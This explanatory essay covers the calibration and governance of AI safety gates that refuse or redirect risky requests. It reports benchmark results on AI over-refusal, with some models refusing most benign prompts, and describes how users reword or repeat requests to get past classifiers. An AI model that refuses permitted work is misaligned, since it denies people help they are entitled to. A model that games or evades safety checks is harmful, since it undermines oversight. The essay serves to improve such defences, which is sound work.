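Medical researchers have a ready-made tool for such comparisons, called decision curve analysis. It scores a binary decision, such as whether to treat a patient, by its net benefit. For a gate that flags requests above a threshold t, out of n requests in all:

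net benefit = (harmful requests flagged)/n − (benign requests flagged)/n × t/(1 − t)

As *Decision curve analysis* explains, the threshold determines which cases to flag, and its odds set the weight of a false positive. Multiplying by 100,000 gives these values for the invented traffic.

| Threshold | Gate | Flag everything | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 55 | −909 | 0 |
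| 0.1 | 30 | −11,000 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.01, the gate is as useful as one that stopped 55 harmful requests and no benign ones. A decision curve plots these values over a range of thresholds. Vickers and colleagues suggest labelling the axes "benefit" and "preference", since the threshold reflects how much someone minds each kind of error.

The curve for a safety gate should start at a threshold of 0.001 or below. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which concerns screening for opioid misuse, plots thresholds from 0.05 to 0.50, a range that would leave out the gate's lower threshold.

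A gate with three actions needs two net benefits, one for withholding a full answer and one for refusing. They combine exactly:

loss saved compared with always complying = n × [(c1 − d1) × net benefit at the lower threshold + (d1 − r1) × net benefit at the upper threshold]

In the example, this gives 5,144 + 76 = 5,220, the difference between 10,000 and 4,780. Nearly all the saving comes from deciding whom to answer in full. A gate with more than two classes of request, such as Derner's, needs an extension like the one in *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models*.

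According to *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025), choosing a model by net benefit or by average loss always gives the same result at a given threshold, but the area under a decision curve has no meaningful interpretation. An operator who wants one number for a range of thresholds can use the measure Flores and colleagues propose, which averages the loss only over the loss ratios that experts consider plausible. Their analysis assumes that the base rate stays the same after deployment, so it needs repeating when misuse becomes more or less common.

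### What a clean test proves

Derner's test of 142 unsafe instructions produced no failures, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − f)^142, which is 24% when f is 1% and 5% when f is 2.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same upper limit.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible |
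|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 75 | 3.9% |
| 142 | 2.1% |
| 703 | 0.43% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The trials also have to be independent. In *RefusalBench*, seven of 19 models refused all 75 trials of biology prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse, and the reported confidence interval for each model's refusal rate starts at 95.1%. But the 75 trials were 15 prompts, each run five times. If a model tends to treat a prompt the same way every time, the test is closer to 15 independent trials than to 75, and a model that fails on 10% of such prompts could plausibly still refuse all 15.

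Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 trials if none fail and about 4,700 if one does. Either number is feasible for an automated test of a cyber classifier but hard to reach when a biologist has to write each prompt. The bound applies only to requests like those in the test, not to requests from people who search for prompts that cause failures.

### What the gate never learns

When a gate refuses a request, nobody finds out what the user would have done with the answer. Answered requests leave at least some evidence, such as later messages or reports of abuse, but refused ones leave almost none, so mistaken refusals don't correct themselves.

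Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 toxicology questions a 0.5 probability of being harmful, when only 20 of them are. The gate refuses them all, for a loss of 3,920. Redirecting them would have lost only 1,080, but the developers can't learn this from outcomes because the questions were never answered. If they then retrain the classifier with the refused requests as examples of harm, they will make the mistake permanent.

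Appeals help test a threshold, but the people who appeal are not typical of those refused. Many honest users leave instead of appealing, while a malicious user with a good cover story has a strong incentive to appeal. A high rate of successful appeals shows that something is wrong, but not how many other users the system refused by mistake.

The operator therefore also needs reviewers to label a random sample of refused and redirected requests, without seeing the gate's score or decision. For refusals, a small sample is often enough. If reviewers find 20 harmful requests among 200 refused ones, the true share is probably between 7% and 15%, far below the upper threshold of 0.375, so the gate should be redirecting most of that traffic. Two reviewers per request are better than one, because reviewers can disagree. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) had three security experts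 grade how close each of 430 requests came to asking for a usable attack. In 18% of the comparisons between two experts, one put the request on the safe side of the line and the other put it on the risky side.

On mild subjects, an operator could go further and answer a small random sample of the requests the gate would have redirected, then watch for signs of misuse. At p = 0.02, answering a request instead of redirecting it raises the expected loss from 1.08 to 2.00, so 1,000 trials would add 920 units of loss. That much added loss might be justified to learn about spam, but it would be indefensible for pathogens.

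### Benchmarks that count both errors

Public benchmarks show how current models compare, but they can't replace tests on an operator's own traffic. The useful ones measure both overblocking and unsafe compliance on the same models, because neither predicts the other. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation between the two across 21 open-weight models, most of them small and some years old (r = −0.03). Airavata refused 41% of benign prompts and still complied with 12% of toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept both rates below 1%. The study's two automated judges agreed closely about refusals but much less about which answers were harmful, so the unsafe compliance rates are less certain.

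*RefusalBench* combines both errors into one score, Youden's J, which is the share of dual-use prompts refused minus the share of benign prompts refused. A model that always complies or always refuses scores zero. The next table gives some results from May 2026.

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
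| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |

Kimi K2.6 refused the most and barely distinguished between benign and dual-use prompts. Refusals of benign prompts more than doubled from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, with no improvement on dual-use prompts because Opus 4.6 already refused them all.

J weights the two error rates equally, so when one request in 1,000 is harmful, ranking models by J means counting a harmful answer as 999 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. At that base rate, Opus 4.6 makes about 1,650 more wrongful refusals than Grok 4.20 for each additional harmful request it stops. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* defines a similar figure, the number of extra reviews per avoided error, which is the ratio of losses at which two rules are equally good. An operator who considers a harmful answer 5,000 times as bad as a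 wrongful refusal should prefer Opus 4.6 despite its lower J. The comparison also depends on classing the dual-use prompts as harmful. They describe legitimate research on dangerous proteins, so a virologist might count many of those refusals as errors.

In November 2026, Saebo and colleagues scored ten models on 1,290 cybersecurity requests. Each of 430 tasks came in three forms: explaining a flaw, writing a proof of concept that demonstrates it, and writing a working exploit. They counted explanations and the weaker proofs of concept as safe, and the rest as risky. Five of the seven closed models refused all 703 risky requests, but they refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones too. The three open-weight models hardly ever refused, and they completed about 60% of the risky tasks in a subset with automatic checks.

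None of the ten models did as well as a rule that needs no judgement, which is to explain every flaw and refuse everything else. That rule would score 0.733 on the same measure as J, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.724. The models did especially badly on proofs of concept, where a gate should separate mild requests from dangerous ones. The five strict models refused every proof of concept. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the weaker ones but only 76% of the stronger ones, when it should have refused the stronger ones more often.

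The benchmark counts a switch to a weaker model as a refusal, and nearly all of Claude Opus 5.5's recorded refusals were such switches. A loss table for a gate with three actions would assign these switches a smaller loss than outright refusals. The benchmark also recorded refusals in 12 cases where Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in the workspace. For agents, testers should check what the user ends up with as well as the last message.

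### When users respond to the gate

These tests all treat requests as fixed, but people change what they submit once they know how a classifier will judge it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their homes. Once parents learn this, they add books that nobody reads, and the number no longer predicts success.

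In their model, one player publishes a classifier, and a second player sees it and may alter the input before the classifier judges it. Altering the input takes effort, so the second player does it only if a favourable decision is worth more than that effort. The first player wants to classify people correctly by their original features, so the best rule is the one that is most accurate after everyone has responded to it, which may differ from the rule that would have been most accurate on past data.

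Suppose each harmful user in the invented traffic can lower a request's score by one group, and does so if this gets a full answer. The 27 harmful requests at p = 0.03 then move into the group at 0.002, and the total loss rises from 4,780 to 7,345. Harmful requests now make up 0.5% of that group, so its calibrated probability of 0.002 is too low, even though the classifier has not changed.

The operator might respond by redirecting that group as well. On the original traffic, this was worthwhile only if c1 was above 504. Once the gate redirects the group at 0.002, the 18 harmful requests that started there will move into the lowest group and get full answers. If the operator accounts for how users will respond to each cut-off, the break-even point is 338. Using the new traffic without accounting for further movement gives 205. An operator with a c1 of 250 who refits the thresholds to last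 month's traffic would therefore tighten the gate and make things worse.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when they had only a rough estimate of the spammers' effort and the spammers did little gaming. Text is a harder case for a safety gate because rewording a request takes almost no effort. Their model therefore gives more weight to evidence that is hard to change, such as a verified employer or a long account history, than to anything the user types.

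Tightening a cut-off to compensate for gaming also harms legitimate users. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, show that more conservative boundaries benefit the institution at the expense of the people it classifies. In the example, the stricter gate redirects 8,982 more benign requests.

### Repeated attempts

A low miss rate per request gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^n. That is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after a hundred and 95% after three hundred. Keeping the chance below 1% over a hundred attempts would require a miss rate of about 0.01% per attempt.

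Real attempts aren't independent. If a gate always treats the same text the same way, repeating a refused request doesn't help the user, so the true figure may be lower than 63%. It may also be higher, since a user who learns from each refusal is more likely to succeed on the next attempt.

No single-request classifier is likely to reach 0.01%, so the gate should combine evidence across each account's requests. Suppose the classifier flags 20% of requests from a malicious account and 1% of those from an honest one. Each flag then multiplies the odds that the account is malicious by 20, and each unflagged request multiplies them by about 0.81. If one account in 1,000 is malicious, three flags in 20 requests raise the probability from 0.001 to about 0.18. Three flags in 300 requests, the average for an honest account, lower it almost to zero. A rule that suspends accounts after three flags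 would suspend both of these accounts and eventually most heavy users.

The multiplication overstates the evidence when the flags share a cause. A toxicologist who asks ten questions about the same poison in a week may get ten flags, but these are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Flags should also lose weight as they age, or a month with many flags would count against an honest user forever. The method also becomes less reliable when people share accounts or hold several, which is another reason to verify identity before giving access to the most dangerous abilities.

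### Secrecy, random cut-offs and honest users

Hardt and colleagues call keeping the cut-off secret "not a robust solution", because details leak and outsiders can learn the rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) simulates how fast this happens when people who want a favourable decision from a fraud classifier pool reports of its past decisions. A hidden classifier did well at first but lost its advantage within 100 reports.

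Their alternative is to publish two classifiers and pick one at random for each decision. Someone who could satisfy either classifier may find it too much effort to satisfy both, and can't know which one will apply. At the level of effort where randomising helped most, it raised accuracy by 8 to 15 percentage points on three datasets, and the gain remained under full disclosure. The gain disappeared when changing the input took almost no effort, which is a problem for gates that judge text, because text is easy to reword.

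In a chat system, random classifiers have the same drawbacks as the random answers of Nguyen and Tran-Thanh. Identical requests get different treatment, and a user can ask again, whereas each person in the simulation gets only one decision. The gate could choose a classifier at random once per account and keep it, but then the user can gradually learn which one applies.

The theory doesn't settle whether people should see the outcome of the random choice before they respond. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, prove that in their worst-case setting, the classifier's designer does better when people see it first. The randomness protects the designer against an adversary who chooses which person comes next, and revealing the outcome helps with people who merely respond to the rule. Hiding the rule itself can backfire if, as in *Strategic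 Classification in the Dark* (2021), a firm has designed its classifier for people who know the rule. People then respond to a guess, and a small error in the guess can put many of them on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

For a safety gate, the operator can resolve most of the conflict by publishing the policy and withholding the scores, as long as the gate remains acceptable if the cut-off leaks. Honest users need to know which subjects the gate restricts, when it has redirected them, why, and how to appeal. Knowing that the lower threshold is 0.0104 would not help a chemist, but a score returned with every request would be very useful to someone probing the gate. Independent auditors should see both the policy and the scores.

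### Who may change what

A gate can go wrong because the losses have changed, the scores no longer match the observed frequencies, or someone has moved a cut-off for another reason. Each cause needs a different repair, and different people should approve each repair.

| What has happened | What to change | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome has become better or worse, for example through a more capable model, a better fallback or a longer review queue | Loss table, then both thresholds | The executive accountable for misuse, after hearing subject experts and someone who speaks for users |
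| New traffic, a new model or adapting users have changed how often requests with a given score are harmful | Calibration map or base rate | The classifier team, after a check by someone who did not fit the map |
| A fixed limit has changed, such as the number of reviews per day | Cut-off | Whoever set the limit |
| An attack is under way | Temporary, stricter cut-off with an expiry date | The safety lead on duty, with a review within days |

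*Confidence Is Not a Promise* makes the same point about the first row. The people accountable for the process have to decide which error is worse, because statistics can't determine it. Engineers shouldn't settle it by adjusting a cut-off until the complaints stop. A rise in complaints is a reason to sample the redirected traffic. The calibration needs changing if p was too high in that sample, and d0 needs changing if p was right but the redirected answers were useless.

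The calibration needs checking on a schedule as well as after incidents. When changes in that audit's traffic made the model worse, rechecking the threshold in every time window kept the gate's accuracy on target more often than the alternatives did. An automatic retraining loop failed to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance.

Any loosening should also pass a test for exploitation. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh borrow the principle of adaptation safety from game theory. It requires that a player who adapts to an opponent not become easier to exploit. For a gate, this means the new version should let through no more than the old one when testers actively try to get past it, unless the loss table's owner has accepted the difference in writing.

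Operators should change one part of the gate at a time. When Anthropic cut its biology fallbacks in August 2026, it improved the classifier and moved the boundary together, so readers can't tell how much each change contributed to the published drop in fallbacks. Operators can first run the new gate on live traffic without acting on its decisions, while the old gate stays in force. Reviewers then need to label only the requests on which the two gates disagree, because the rest don't affect the difference in loss.
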